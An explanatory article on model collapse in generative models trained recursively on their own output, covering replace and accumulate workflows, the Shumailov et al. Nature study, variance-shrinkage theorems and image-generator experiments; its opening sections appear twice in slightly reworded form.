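# Model collapse from recursive training on synthetic data, and the replies to it

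## What it means to train a model on model output

Model collapse is the degradation of generative AI models over repeated rounds of training in which each model learns from text, images or other data that earlier models produced. The models usually lose rare material first, such as unusual words, minority ways of speaking and obscure facts. If the rounds continue, their output can become repetitive or senseless. Researchers agree that the effect occurs under some conditions, and they have reproduced it in systems as simple as a bell curve and as complicated as a language model. They disagree about how closely those conditions resemble the way developers train models, and about what the effect means for developers who deliberately use one model to produce training data for the next.

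In this dispute, "real data" means data from the source a model is meant to learn, usually text or images made by people. "Synthetic data" means model output used to train a model.

### What a generative model learns

A generative model learns a probability distribution, which is in effect a list of everything the model might produce, with a probability attached to each item. For a language model, the items are possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words. *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where "blue", "green" and "clear" are likely continuations and "refrigerator" is not. The simplest language models estimate probabilities by counting. If "Chinese" occurs 400 times in a million words, its estimated probability is 0.0004. A large language model uses a neural network instead,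 which can give sensible probabilities to sentences nobody has written before, but it also learns a probability distribution over next tokens.

A program produces text by sampling, which means drawing a next word at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and drawing again. A sample only roughly matches the distribution it was drawn from, and the match is worst for rare items. In a thousand words drawn with the counted frequencies, "Chinese" appears 0.4 times on average, and about two thirds of such samples don't contain it. A second model that learned by counting words in a sample without "Chinese" would give the word a probability of zero.

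The tail of a distribution is its rare, low-probability part. Leqi Liu, an AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, explained in Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs* that a model may go on describing furry cats very well while it loses the rarer hairless ones. A model may also lose the phrasing of minority groups, which is rarer in the training text than that of the majority. Developers often thin out the tail on purpose by setting a parameter called temperature below 1, which makes likely words even more likely and the output more predictable.

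### Test loss and perplexity

Developers evaluate a model by measuring how much probability it gives to a test set of real data held back from training. Test loss is the model's average error on this data. For a language model, it is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to each word. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on a more readable scale. *N-Grams and Language Models* (Singh, 2023) defines it as the Nth root of the inverse probability of a test set of N words. A better model gives the test set a higher probability, so its loss and perplexity are lower. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words.

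If a model gives the four words of a test text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. A successor model that has almost lost the third and rarest word might give it a probability of 1/2,048 and leave the other three unchanged. The product would then fall to 1/65,536 and the perplexity would rise to 16. If the successor gave that word a probability of zero, the perplexity would be infinite.

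Four words is a very short test, though. In a thousand-word text, the same slip on one word would raise the perplexity from 4 to only about 4.02. Damage to the tail affects perplexity in proportion to how often tail words occur in the test text, so a model can lose a good deal of rare content before its perplexity rises much.

Real perplexity values are larger. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports that OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, had a perplexity of 115 on Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of data, lowered it to 34.

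### The loop and three ways to run it

Recursive training means fitting a model to a dataset, sampling a new dataset from that model, fitting the next model to the new dataset, and so on. Each round of fitting and sampling is called a generation.

Suppose a bag of 100 balls represents the real data, with 60 red, 30 blue, 9 green and 1 gold. A second bag represents a synthetic dataset. Someone draws a ball from the first bag, puts it back, and adds a new ball of the same colour to the second, repeating this 100 times. The second bag will hold about 60 red balls and 30 blue ones. The chance that it holds no gold ball is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%, while the chance that it holds no green ball is below one in ten thousand.

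Gold disappears by chance, not because the procedure favours red. A harmless gene variant can die out in a small population in much the same way, which biologists call genetic drift. Once gold is gone it can't return, because nobody can draw a gold ball from a bag that has none. Yarin Gal, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford and a co-author of the Shumailov paper, said in Communications of the ACM's *The Collapse of GPT* that events that go unsampled "will never appear again".

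What happens next depends on what becomes of the old bags.

Under the *replace* workflow, each generation trains only on the output of the one before, and all earlier data is discarded. In a simple model where each generation is a random sample of words from the last, words drop out until only one is left. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved for word-like data that the time until a word vanishes grows roughly in proportion to the number of times it occurred in the original corpus.

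Under the *accumulate* workflow, each generation trains on the original real data and all earlier synthetic data. The copier keeps every bag and pours them together. After nine rounds the pool holds a thousand balls, a tenth of them original. That share keeps shrinking towards zero, but the original gold ball never leaves the pool. The mix of colours still drifts a little, in smaller steps each round, because each new bag is a smaller fraction of the pool.

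The third workflow, *accumulate and subsample*, also keeps everything, but each generation trains on a fixed-size sample of the pool. The copier draws a hundred balls and works from those. If the sample misses the gold ball, that generation's model produces no gold, but the ball stays in the pool and a later sample may include it. The amount of real data each model sees still declines, and after nine rounds about ten of the hundred balls drawn are real.

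Much of the debate about collapse is over which of these workflows resembles practice. Replace is convenient for theory because the training set stays the same size and generations are easy to compare. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, object that nobody deletes and regenerates the internet after training each new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that training sets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 1 to 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. Accumulate is also implausible in one respect, because it requires computing power to grow with the pool, and Kazdan and colleagues introduced the subsampling version for that reason. Still, I think replace is more than a theoretical convenience, because a developer who trained each model only on its predecessor's output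 would be following it exactly.

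## What it means to train a model on model output

Model collapse is the degradation of generative AI models over repeated rounds of training in which each model learns from text, images or other data that earlier models produced. Rare material, such as unusual words, minority ways of speaking and obscure facts, usually disappears first. If the rounds continue, the output can become repetitive or senseless. Researchers agree that the effect occurs under some conditions, and they have reproduced it in systems ranging from simple bell curves to language models. They disagree about how closely those conditions resemble the way developers train models, and about what the effect means for developers who deliberately use one model to produce training material for the next.

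In this dispute, real data come from the source a model is meant to learn, usually text or images made by people. Synthetic data are model output used to train a model.

### What a generative model learns

A generative model learns a probability distribution, which is in effect a list of everything the model might produce and how probable each item is. For a language model, the items are possible next tokens (words or parts of words). *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", which is likely to be followed by "blue", "green" or "clear", but not by "refrigerator". The simplest language models estimate probabilities by counting. If "Chinese" occurs 400 times in a million words, its estimated probability is 0.0004. A large language model replaces the counting with a neural network, which can give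 sensible probabilities to sentences nobody has written before, but it still learns a probability distribution.

To produce text by sampling, a program draws the next word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A sample only roughly matches the distribution it was drawn from, and the match is worst for rare items. In a thousand words drawn independently at the counted frequencies, "Chinese" appears 0.4 times on average, and about two-thirds of such samples don't contain it at all. A second model that learned by counting words in a sample without "Chinese" would give the word a probability of zero.

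The tail of a distribution is its rare, low-probability part. Leqi Liu, an AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, said in Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs* that a model may keep describing furry cats very well but lose the ability to describe hairless ones. A model may also lose the phrasing of minority groups, which is rarer in the training text than that of the majority. Developers often thin the tail on purpose by setting a parameter called temperature below 1, which makes likely words even more likely.

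### Test loss and perplexity

Developers evaluate a model by holding back some real data during training and then checking how much probability the model assigns to this unseen test set, with better models assigning more. Test loss is the model's average error on such data. For a language model, it is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to each word. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on a more readable scale, where lower is better. *N-Grams and Language Models* (Singh, 2023) defines it as the Nth root of the inverse probability of a test set of N words. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words.

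If a model gives the four words of a test text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. A successor model might give the same probabilities to every word except the third and rarest, which it has almost lost and now gives a probability of 1/2,048. The product then falls to 1/65,536 and the perplexity rises to 16. If the successor gave that word a probability of zero, the perplexity would be infinite.

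If the test text had a thousand words instead of four, the same error on one word would raise the perplexity from 4 to only about 4.02. Damage to the tail affects perplexity in proportion to how often tail words occur in the test text, so a model can lose a good deal of rare content before the average changes much.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 115 before fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of data, and 34 afterward.

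### The loop and three ways to run it

Recursive training fits a model to some data, samples a new dataset from the model, and trains the next model on that dataset. Each round of fitting and sampling is called a generation.

A bag of 60 red balls, 30 blue, 9 green and 1 gold can represent the real data, and a second, empty bag the synthetic dataset. Someone draws a ball from the first bag, puts it back, and adds a new ball of the same colour to the second, repeating this a hundred times. The second bag will hold about 60 red balls and about 30 blue ones. The chance that it holds no gold ball is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%, and the chance that it holds no green ball is below one in ten thousand.

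Gold disappears by chance, not because the procedure favours red. A harmless gene variant can die out in a small population in much the same way, which biologists call genetic drift. Once gold is gone it cannot return, because nobody can draw a gold ball from a bag without one. Yarin Gal, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford who worked with Shumailov, made the same point in Communications of the ACM's *The Collapse of GPT*, saying that events that go unsampled "will never appear again".

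What happens next depends on what becomes of the old bags.

Under the *replace* workflow, each generation trains only on the output of the one before. In the bag example, the copier throws away each bag after copying it, and colours drop out until only one is left. Words can vanish in the same way, and *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) showed that the time this takes grows roughly in line with the number of times the word occurred in the original corpus.

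Under the *accumulate* workflow, each generation trains on the original real data plus all earlier synthetic data. The copier keeps every bag and pours them together. After nine rounds the pool holds a thousand balls, a tenth of them original. That share keeps shrinking towards zero, but the first gold ball stays in the pool. The mix of colours still drifts a little, in smaller steps each round, because each new bag is a smaller fraction of the pool.

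The *accumulate and subsample* workflow also keeps everything, but trains each generation on a fixed-size sample of the pool. The copier scoops out a hundred balls and works from those. If the scoop misses the gold ball, that generation's model produces no gold, but the ball stays in the pool and a later scoop may catch it. The amount of real data behind each model does decline. After nine rounds, about ten balls in a scoop of a hundred are real data.

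Much of the debate over collapse is about which of these workflows resembles practice. Replace is convenient for theory because the training set stays the same size and generations are easy to compare. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object in *Collapse or Thrive?* that nobody deletes and regenerates the internet after training each new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that training sets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 1 to 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. Accumulate is also implausible in one respect, because computing power must grow along with the pool, so Kazdan and colleagues introduced the subsampling version. Still, a developer who trained each new model only on its predecessor's output would be following replace exactly.

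The names of these workflows vary. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) uses "discard" for "replace" and "augment" for "accumulate", and adds that developers could choose among potentially millions of other workflows.

The bag is also a simplification because a neural network does more than count colours. Its errors can introduce colours that the original bag never held. Most of these are nonsense, and they accumulate when models are repeatedly trained on unchecked output. Some might be worth keeping, but someone would have to check them.

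### Two routes into the training set

Developers can train on synthetic data without intending to, because they collect much of their text from the web, where people post a great deal of what chatbots write for them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, and The Star's *When AI's output is a threat to AI itself* (2024) reports that an unknown share of them reaches the internet. There is no reliable way to tell such text from human writing. The web also mixes the output of many companies' models, so a new model trains on text from its competitors' models as well as its own predecessors. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) examines this situation. People do filter some of the output before it reaches the web, as Gal observed in Communications of the ACM, because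 they tend not to post answers that are false or make no sense.

Developers also train on model output deliberately, by prompting a strong model to write training material for a successor. According to *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the French company PleIAs and several universities, many frontier laboratories now build internal datasets this way to supplement web text. Some have a model rephrase existing web pages. Others add reasoning traces, the written-out steps towards an answer, which are scarce on the ordinary web. PleIAs went further and built an entirely synthetic corpus of almost 80 billion tokens. The team first trained two smaller models on a frontier model's output, then used them to write questions and worked answers based on passages from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Model output was therefore used for training twice in succession, though the Wikipedia passages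 tied the content to human sources. *It's All Training* warns that recursive training risks collapse and that unverified errors can enter the training data.

Training a model on another model's output once or twice is very different from doing so in an open-ended loop. Gal thinks that collapse requires many steps, each dependent on the one before, and that a single use of synthetic data, for example to supplement scarce medical images, does not risk collapse.

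Developers who deliberately generate training data have more control than those who scrape it from the web. They can choose the prompts, keep the real data separate, and install a verifier, which is anything that accepts or rejects model output before it is used for training, such as a program, a proof checker, a person or another model. In the bag analogy, the verifier inspects each ball before it goes into the new bag, so it can keep useful new colours and discard bad copies.

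Deliberate training on model output matters to forecasts of AI progress. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, has predicted that developers will run out of new human text between 2026 and 2032. If they do, further gains from data must come largely from other sources, and model output is the obvious candidate. Some forecasters also expect AI systems to do much of the work of building their successors. One way to do that is weak-to-strong bootstrapping, which uses a weaker model's outputs or judgements to train a stronger one, then repeats the step. Pablo Villalobos, a researcher at Epoch, described the hope to Communications of the ACM as "basically the opposite of model collapse", with each model generating better data for the next. He was unsure whether this is possible but saw some signs that it could be.

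If training one model on another's output necessarily loses information, that hope fails, and developers would need some other source of improvement. A milder problem would also weaken forecasts of fast progress. Developers plan around scaling laws, which relate a model's test loss to its size or the amount of its training data. Yunzhen Feng, a doctoral student at New York University, told the same magazine that naively mixing real and synthetic data can slow the gains from scale, so that a developer needs much more data and computing power to reach similar performance. Unintended contamination of the web makes good data more expensive to collect. A defect in deliberate training on synthetic data would damage the forecasts more, because they assume that synthetic data will replace data from the web.

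### Where the term came from

The name "model collapse" dates from a 2023 preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*, by Ilia Shumailov, Gal, the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson and others. Anderson wrote on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that the group first called the effect "model dementia", but dropped that name after a colleague whose father had had dementia objected. The preprint's title was one of five suggestions from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. To illustrate the effect, Anderson imagined training a model on Mozart, getting output like Salieri's, and training the next model on that output, then asked what the fifth generation would sound like. He also credited the writer Ted Chiang, who had said months earlier that copies of copies get worse.

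Model collapse is easy to confuse with mode collapse, in which a single model's output narrows to a few typical answers, for example after training on human preferences. Mode collapse doesn't involve successive generations of models. Even specialists define model collapse in different ways, and Kazdan and colleagues list several definitions in use.

By the spring of 2024, model collapse was already being described through images of inbreeding and mad cow disease. Nerlich (2024), in *From contamination to collapse*, traced how the idea and these images had spread since mid-2023. The mad cow comparison came through a rival name, Model Autophagy Disorder (MAD). In July 2024, *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of the model collapse study. It included a chain of fine-tuned models in which a prompt about church architecture led to a list of jackrabbits by the ninth generation. The press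 release, carried by Nature Asia, described "unrelated nonsense" within a few generations. Semafor's *AI models could collapse if trained on their own materials, study shows* (2024) warned of a tipping point for the whole web.

Popular Science's *AI trained on AI churns out gibberish garbage* discussed the result alongside a proposal by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to train new systems on the output of old ones. The article treated the two as equivalent, but the experiment fed successive generations of models unfiltered output, unlike a developer who selects and checks what a new model learns from. Gal later told Communications of the ACM that collapse was an important consideration but not the imminent disaster that some news reports described. Shumailov told Science News that ordinary users were unlikely to notice it because companies watch their data closely.

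The stronger reading, that collapse is inevitable, has nonetheless survived. In April 2026, Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* described collapse, rather than superintelligence, as the most likely outcome for models that learn from themselves. The *Nature* article supports both readings to some extent. Shumailov and colleagues blame "indiscriminate use" of model output in the abstract, but in the introduction they call the process inevitable even under almost ideal conditions for learning.

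## The case that recursive training destroys the data distribution

The belief that collapse is inevitable rests largely on the *Nature* article, in which Shumailov and colleagues combined a definition, two mathematical models and an experiment on a language model. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about the tail of the data distribution, from late collapse, in which it converges on a distribution that has little in common with the original and often has much less variety.

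Early collapse is easier to demonstrate because a model can lose rare content in a single generation. The case for late collapse relies more on theorems about loops that run forever, since most experiments on neural networks stop after ten generations or fewer.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error that compound from one generation to the next. They consider the most important to be statistical error, the chance loss of rare items from a finite sample. This error would disappear with an infinite sample.

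Expressivity error occurs when a model is too simple for its data. Suppose the data form two clusters, one around 0 and the other around 10, and the model can only be a single bell curve. The best fit has its peak at 5, where there were no data, and collecting more data doesn't help. In the absence of other errors, this happens only once, because the second model is trained on the first model's output, a single bell curve that it can fit perfectly.

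Approximation error comes from the training procedure. Gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's parameters step by step, favours some solutions over others, and the objective it minimises may not match what the developer wants. This error would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

Errors from any source end up in the next training set, where nothing marks them as errors. For example, an overfitted model may give high probability to a region where the original data had very little. The next model then trains on samples from that region as if they were real data. More flexible models don't necessarily avoid this problem, because the flexibility that lets a model closely match the true distribution also lets it fit the noise in its training sample.

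### What repeated sampling does to a distribution

Shumailov and colleagues isolated the effect of statistical error by analysing a model that makes no other kind of error. The data consist of discrete outcomes, such as words. Each model learns the exact frequencies in its training sample, and each new sample consists of M random draws from the latest model. No other data are added, so this is the replace workflow.

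One draw misses an outcome of probability q with probability 1 − q, and all M draws miss it with probability (1 − q)^M. If q is 0.001 and M is 1,000, that is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The gold ball in a bag of a hundred had about the same chance of vanishing, because its expected number of appearances was also one. With three expected appearances the chance falls to about 5%, and with ten to about 1 in 23,000. A single generation therefore puts at risk only outcomes expected to appear at most a few times in its sample. A corpus a thousand times larger protects words a thousand times rarer, but even rarer words remain at risk.

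An outcome that survives one generation can still disappear in the next. If it appeared once in the new sample, its frequency is again one in a thousand and it faces the same 37% risk. If it appeared twice, the risk is about 14%. If it didn't appear, its frequency is now zero and, as with the gold ball, can't recover. Averaged over these cases, the probability that the outcome has disappeared is 53% by the second generation and 84% by the tenth.

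The same logic explains why the chain ends in a single outcome. The number of different outcomes can fall but can't rise. As long as two or more remain, there is some chance, however small, that the coming samples will lose one of them. Given unlimited time, this happens until only one outcome is left. Every draw then produces that outcome, and the model never changes again. Mathematicians call this an absorbing state.

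The outcome that survives need not be the one that was most common at the start. Random sampling doesn't change an outcome's frequency on average, so its expected frequency stays at its original value q. But every frequency eventually reaches either zero or one, so each outcome must have probability q of being the one that survives and probability 1 − q of disappearing. A word that made up 60% of the original text would have a 40% chance of eventually disappearing.

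Shumailov and colleagues extend the argument to neural networks. A computer stores each parameter with limited precision, so a network has a finite number of possible states and moves among them from one generation to the next. If one of those states is a model that always gives the same output, they argue, the chain must eventually reach it. This result is limited because the argument does not indicate how long that would take, and even a small network has an enormous number of possible states. Networks also rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so a word missing from the training sample usually keeps a tiny probability and may reappear by chance, although the new model will have learned nothing from that sample about how to use it.

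### How fast words disappear

Suresh and colleagues calculated how fast this happens. If a word occurs c times in the original corpus, the chance that it still appears after k generations is at least 1 − exp(−c × g), where g is between 1/k and 3/k and depends only on k. For rare words in a large corpus, the true chance is close to this minimum. The formula gives these chances of survival:

| Occurrences in the original corpus | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
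|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

They checked the theory with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. They trained the models on Wikitext-2, the same Wikipedia text that Shumailov's group used, and produced a million tokens in each generation. The number of distinct words remaining stayed close to the predicted range, even for models more complicated than the one the theorem covers. They conclude that common words may take a very large number of generations to disappear. In this test, reducing the vocabulary to one word would take on the order of a million generations.

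The same formula is much less reassuring for rare words. In most collections of text, about half of the distinct words occur only once, and a replace loop would lose most of those within ten generations. The formula also assumes that models learn the frequencies in their training data almost perfectly, and Suresh and colleagues are optimistic only if real language models come close to doing so.

### Why the bell curve narrows

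For numerical data, Shumailov and colleagues modeled recursive training with a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The initial sample can have any shape, as long as its values aren't all identical. In each generation, they calculate the current sample's mean and variance, then draw a new sample of the same size from a Gaussian with that mean and variance. They proved that, as the number of generations grows, the variance goes to zero with probability 1, and the expected distance between the model and the original distribution grows without limit.

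The variance vanishes even though the formula for estimating it is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, because errors multiply. Each generation's variance equals the previous one times a random factor that averages exactly 1. If the factor is 1.5 in one generation and 0.5 in the next, it averages 1, but the variance ends up at 75% of where it started. Over many generations, the variance almost always shrinks towards zero.

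With n samples per generation, a typical run loses about 1/n of its variance each generation. At 100 samples that is about 1%, so roughly a third of the original variance is left after a hundred generations. At a million samples the loss per generation is one part in a million. Suresh and colleagues proved a bound in which the number of generations needed to reduce the spread below a given level also grows in proportion to n. They found similar behaviour for a mixture of two bell curves fitted by an approximate method.

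The growing distance in the other half of the theorem is an average over all possible runs. It grows because in a few runs the variance grows very large before it shrinks, and those runs add enormous distances to the average. Suresh and colleagues showed that the mean settles at a finite value in every run, since samples packed ever more tightly together move it less and less. A typical run produces a narrow spike centred slightly away from the original mean.

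### The language-model experiment

The theory covers models that simply count or fit a curve. To test a neural network, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m on wikitext2. For each 64-token block of the text, they had the fine-tuned model predict the next 64 tokens, producing a synthetic dataset the same size as the original. A model without error would have reproduced the original exactly. They fine-tuned the next model on the synthetic dataset, generated another from it, and continued for nine generations. They ran each experiment five times with different random seeds.

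They generated text with five-way beam search. This method keeps the five most probable continuations at every step and returns the best of them at the end, rather than drawing words at random.

The first model, fine-tuned on real text, had a perplexity of 34. In one version of the experiment, the researchers trained each model for five epochs, or passes through the data, and kept no real data for later generations. The later models' perplexity was 20 to 28 points worse, which would put it between 54 and 62, still far better than the untuned model's 115. In the other version, they trained for ten epochs and added a random 10% of the original data to every generation's training set, and performance degraded only slightly.

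They also used the first model, which was trained on real data, to measure how probable the text from later generations was. More and more of that text consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned a very high probability, which fits the theory of a narrowing distribution. But the text also contained a growing number of sequences that the first model would almost never have produced. The later models had therefore lost variety and begun making new mistakes. The counting model can't produce anything new, so it captures only the loss of variety.

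The text sample that made the article famous starts from a prompt about the builders of English parish church towers. The model trained on real text continued with a muddled passage on Revival architecture, which described an 18th-century church as dating from the late 19th century. Generation 1 placed a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires as well as one in Rome. Generation 5 listed the languages into which something had been translated, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Some of the faults were present before any recursion, as one would expect from such a small model, but the text lost its subject completely only in later generations.

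Small language models tend to repeat themselves, so the jackrabbits might have come from this weakness rather than from recursive training. Shumailov and colleagues tested this by adding a repetition penalty of 2.0. The models avoided repeats by choosing less probable continuations, and the models trained on those continuations did even worse, with perplexity about twice that of the original. Repetition alone therefore doesn't explain the damage. But the penalty also forced the models to write worse text, so it is hard to say how recursive training on fluent, varied text would have fared.

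Several other choices influenced the result, not all in the same direction. At each step the researchers kept the model that did best on real validation text, which they note probably made the collapse milder. They fine-tuned an existing model instead of training one from scratch, citing the carbon emissions of large training runs. They say they could easily reproduce the effect without fine-tuning and with larger models, but the article reports no such experiment. Beam search probably made the collapse worse, because it returns the most probable text and so systematically discards the tail in every generation, whereas random sampling loses it only by chance.

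Shumailov and colleagues conclude that if synthetic text spreads over the web, whoever collected data before then will have a "first mover advantage". They recommend that developers preserve access to the original data and share information about which text came from models. They also regard the loss of the tail as unfair to marginalised groups.

### Fifty generations of the same model

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, came closer to the endless loops of the theory by running fifty generations instead of nine, again with OPT-125m. Their training text was a thousand 64-token blocks of technical writing about software, such as the Python and Rust manuals. In each generation, the latest model wrote a continuation for every block, and only these continuations served as training data. They drew words at random, with a standard setting that excludes the least probable ones, which avoided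 the narrowing effect of beam search.

They compared two ways of running the loop. In one, they fine-tuned the original OPT-125m on the newest synthetic text in every generation. In the other, they continued training the previous generation's model, so changes to the parameters accumulated along with changes in the data.

To measure collapse, the researchers gave every model the same prompts. A separate program that encodes the meaning of sentences then turned each answer into a vector of 384 numbers. The more alike the answers are in meaning, the closer together their vectors lie and the smaller the volume they span. The measure is the logarithm of that volume, compared with the volume at the start.

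After fifty generations, the measure had fallen by 151 for the models that restarted each time and by 1,537 for those that carried on. The volume has 384 dimensions, so these figures mean that the spread in an average direction fell to about two-thirds of its original level in the first case and to less than 2% in the second. The text also became more repetitive. The share of two-word phrases in the output that were distinct fell from a little over 70% to 33% for the restarted models and 25% for the others. Gu and colleagues also calculated a measure of concentration, in effect the chance that two phrases picked at random from the output are the same. In the models that carried on, it rose from about 1 in 10,000 to almost 1 in 10.

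The restarted models lost most of their variety early on. Their measure stood at −139 after five generations, then fluctuated between −108 and −181 for the remaining forty-five without any clear trend. This looks more like a drop followed by a plateau than the gradual contraction Gu and colleagues describe. Models that carried their parameters forward didn't level off. Their measure fell past −1,000 around generation 20 and reached −2,192 at generation 42, with some sharp recoveries in between.

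One possible reason for the plateau is that both this experiment and the one in *Nature* used real text as prompts. People wrote the first half of every exchange in every generation, which may have kept the restarted models from drifting further. Even the loop "without any real data" therefore included some human text. Restarting from the original OPT-125m also matters, because it had already learned from a large body of human text, so each generation began with that knowledge.

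Gu and colleagues consider the version with inherited parameters more realistic. That is true of a company that keeps fine-tuning the same model on its own output. A company that trains every new model from scratch doesn't pass on parameters, but it doesn't get the benefit of a clean starting model either. The evidence also comes from only one run of each kind on a very small model. Their second, more cautious measure barely showed the collapse in the models that inherited parameters, ending at −2.4 after swinging as high as 1,921. Still, the increase in repeated phrases is large and doesn't depend on either measure.

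### Images that look good and all look alike

Experiments with image generators showed the same deterioration. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained a new model from scratch in each generation, which answers one objection to the language-model work. They compared three loops. In the fully synthetic loop, each model trains only on images from earlier models. In the synthetic augmentation loop, each model also trains on a fixed set of real images. In the fresh data loop, each model trains on new real images along with the synthetic ones, as when a company keeps collecting pictures from the web.

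They also measured losses of quality and diversity separately, since a single score would combine them. Precision, the measure of quality, is roughly the share of generated images that could pass for real ones. Recall, the measure of diversity, is roughly the share of real images that have a counterpart among the generated ones. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the two collections as a whole, and lower is better. Alemohammad and colleagues say that a loop suffers from Model Autophagy Disorder if its expected distance from the real distribution grows from one generation to the next.

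They also accounted for sampling bias. People who generate images rarely want a random sample. They pick the best pictures or set the generator to stay close to its most typical output, which looks better but varies less. The researchers represented this bias with a number, λ, where 1 means unbiased sampling and 0 means the model produces only its most typical images.

The main experiments used StyleGAN2, an image generator, trained on 70,000 photographs of faces, and a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, trained on handwritten digits. In the fully synthetic loop with unbiased sampling, quality and diversity both declined steadily. After five generations the faces had visible cross-hatched patterns, which had started as faint flaws in the first model's output and grown stronger with each generation. The digits were illegible by generation 10. Shumailov's group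 had described the same compounding of errors.

With biased sampling (λ = 0.7 for the faces and 0.5 for the digits), the images kept their quality or improved, but diversity fell faster. In one run with λ = 0.8, individual digits still looked real at generation 10, but there was practically only one version of each, and recall was zero. FID rose in all these cases.

This matters for any developer who selects output by how good it looks. Alemohammad and colleagues also proved that, for Gaussian models, the variance goes to zero at any λ up to 1, and does so faster when λ is smaller. This bias has a benefit, because the mean stops drifting sooner when the variance shrinks faster. In a closed loop, a developer can therefore choose whether to lose quality or diversity, but can't keep both.

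In the synthetic augmentation loop, the real faces slowed the decline without stopping it. Quality and diversity fell even when the team trained later models on the synthetic images from all earlier generations. The team concludes that a fixed set of real data "only delays the inevitable degradation". The experiments don't quite establish this, because they cover only a handful of generations, and the degradation may continue or level off after that. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who let data accumulate, dispute the claim of inevitability on this point.

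The fresh data loop gave the most hopeful results, because the models did not keep getting worse. In a Gaussian version, each generation trained on 100 new real samples and 900 synthetic ones. After a few generations, the distance from the real distribution settled at the same level whether the first model was good or poor. The researchers saw the same with handwritten digits, using 2,000 real and 2,000 synthetic images per generation.

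To judge that settled level, they calculated how many real samples a model would need to perform as well without the loop. Synthetic data had helped if this number was higher than the amount of fresh real data in each generation. With unbiased sampling from a Gaussian it always helped, since synthetic samples carry some information about real data used earlier in the loop. With biased sampling, it helped only up to a certain amount and then did harm. The harmless amount didn't grow with the supply of real data, so a developer with ten times as much real data couldn't safely use ten times as much synthetic data. Alemohammad and colleagues regard the biased case as the relevant one because hardly anyone samples without bias in practice.

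### Losing the typical members of a rare group

Most of these experiments measure how much of the whole distribution is left. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) shows how counting a particular rare group's appearances in the output can fail to protect it.

They trained image generators on a collection in which most pictures were T-shirts and 20% were bags. Each generation trained on 128 pictures, some newly sampled from the real collection and the rest generated by the previous model. A classifier decided which generated pictures were bags. The researchers defined a core group of typical bags as those the classifier recognised at least as confidently as the median real bag. In some runs, they added random noise to the model's compressed representations of the synthetic pictures before training the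 next model on them.

With 72 real pictures in each generation and noise added to the other 56, bags still made up more than 20% of the output after six generations. But typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share, compared with 82% in runs without noise. In each generation, the noise had turned some T-shirts into images that the classifier labeled as bags, and had turned typical bags into unusual ones. Because the mislabeled T-shirts added to the total number of bags, that total did not show the loss of typical ones.

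Zhang and colleagues also used their data to separate the effect of chance from the network's own errors. They counted a run as a failure if typical bags ended up below half their proper share. They then calculated how often this would happen if every model exactly reproduced the proportions in its training set, as the discrete counting models of Shumailov's and Suresh's groups do, and compared that rate with the failure rate of real networks in hundreds of independent runs.

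| Real pictures out of 128 | Noise added | Failures if models copied proportions exactly | Failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | no | 22% | 42% |
| 72 | no | 4% | 9% |
| 72 | yes | 21% | 35% |
| 112 | yes | 5% | 8% |

In every case the networks failed more often than chance alone would explain, and in the runs without noise they failed about twice as often. This makes the slow rates in the counting models less reassuring. More data can reduce the damage from sampling, but it may do little about the damage from how a network learns and generates. With 128 pictures per generation, the damage from sampling was naturally large, so these figures are weak evidence of the balance between the two in a model trained on billions of examples.

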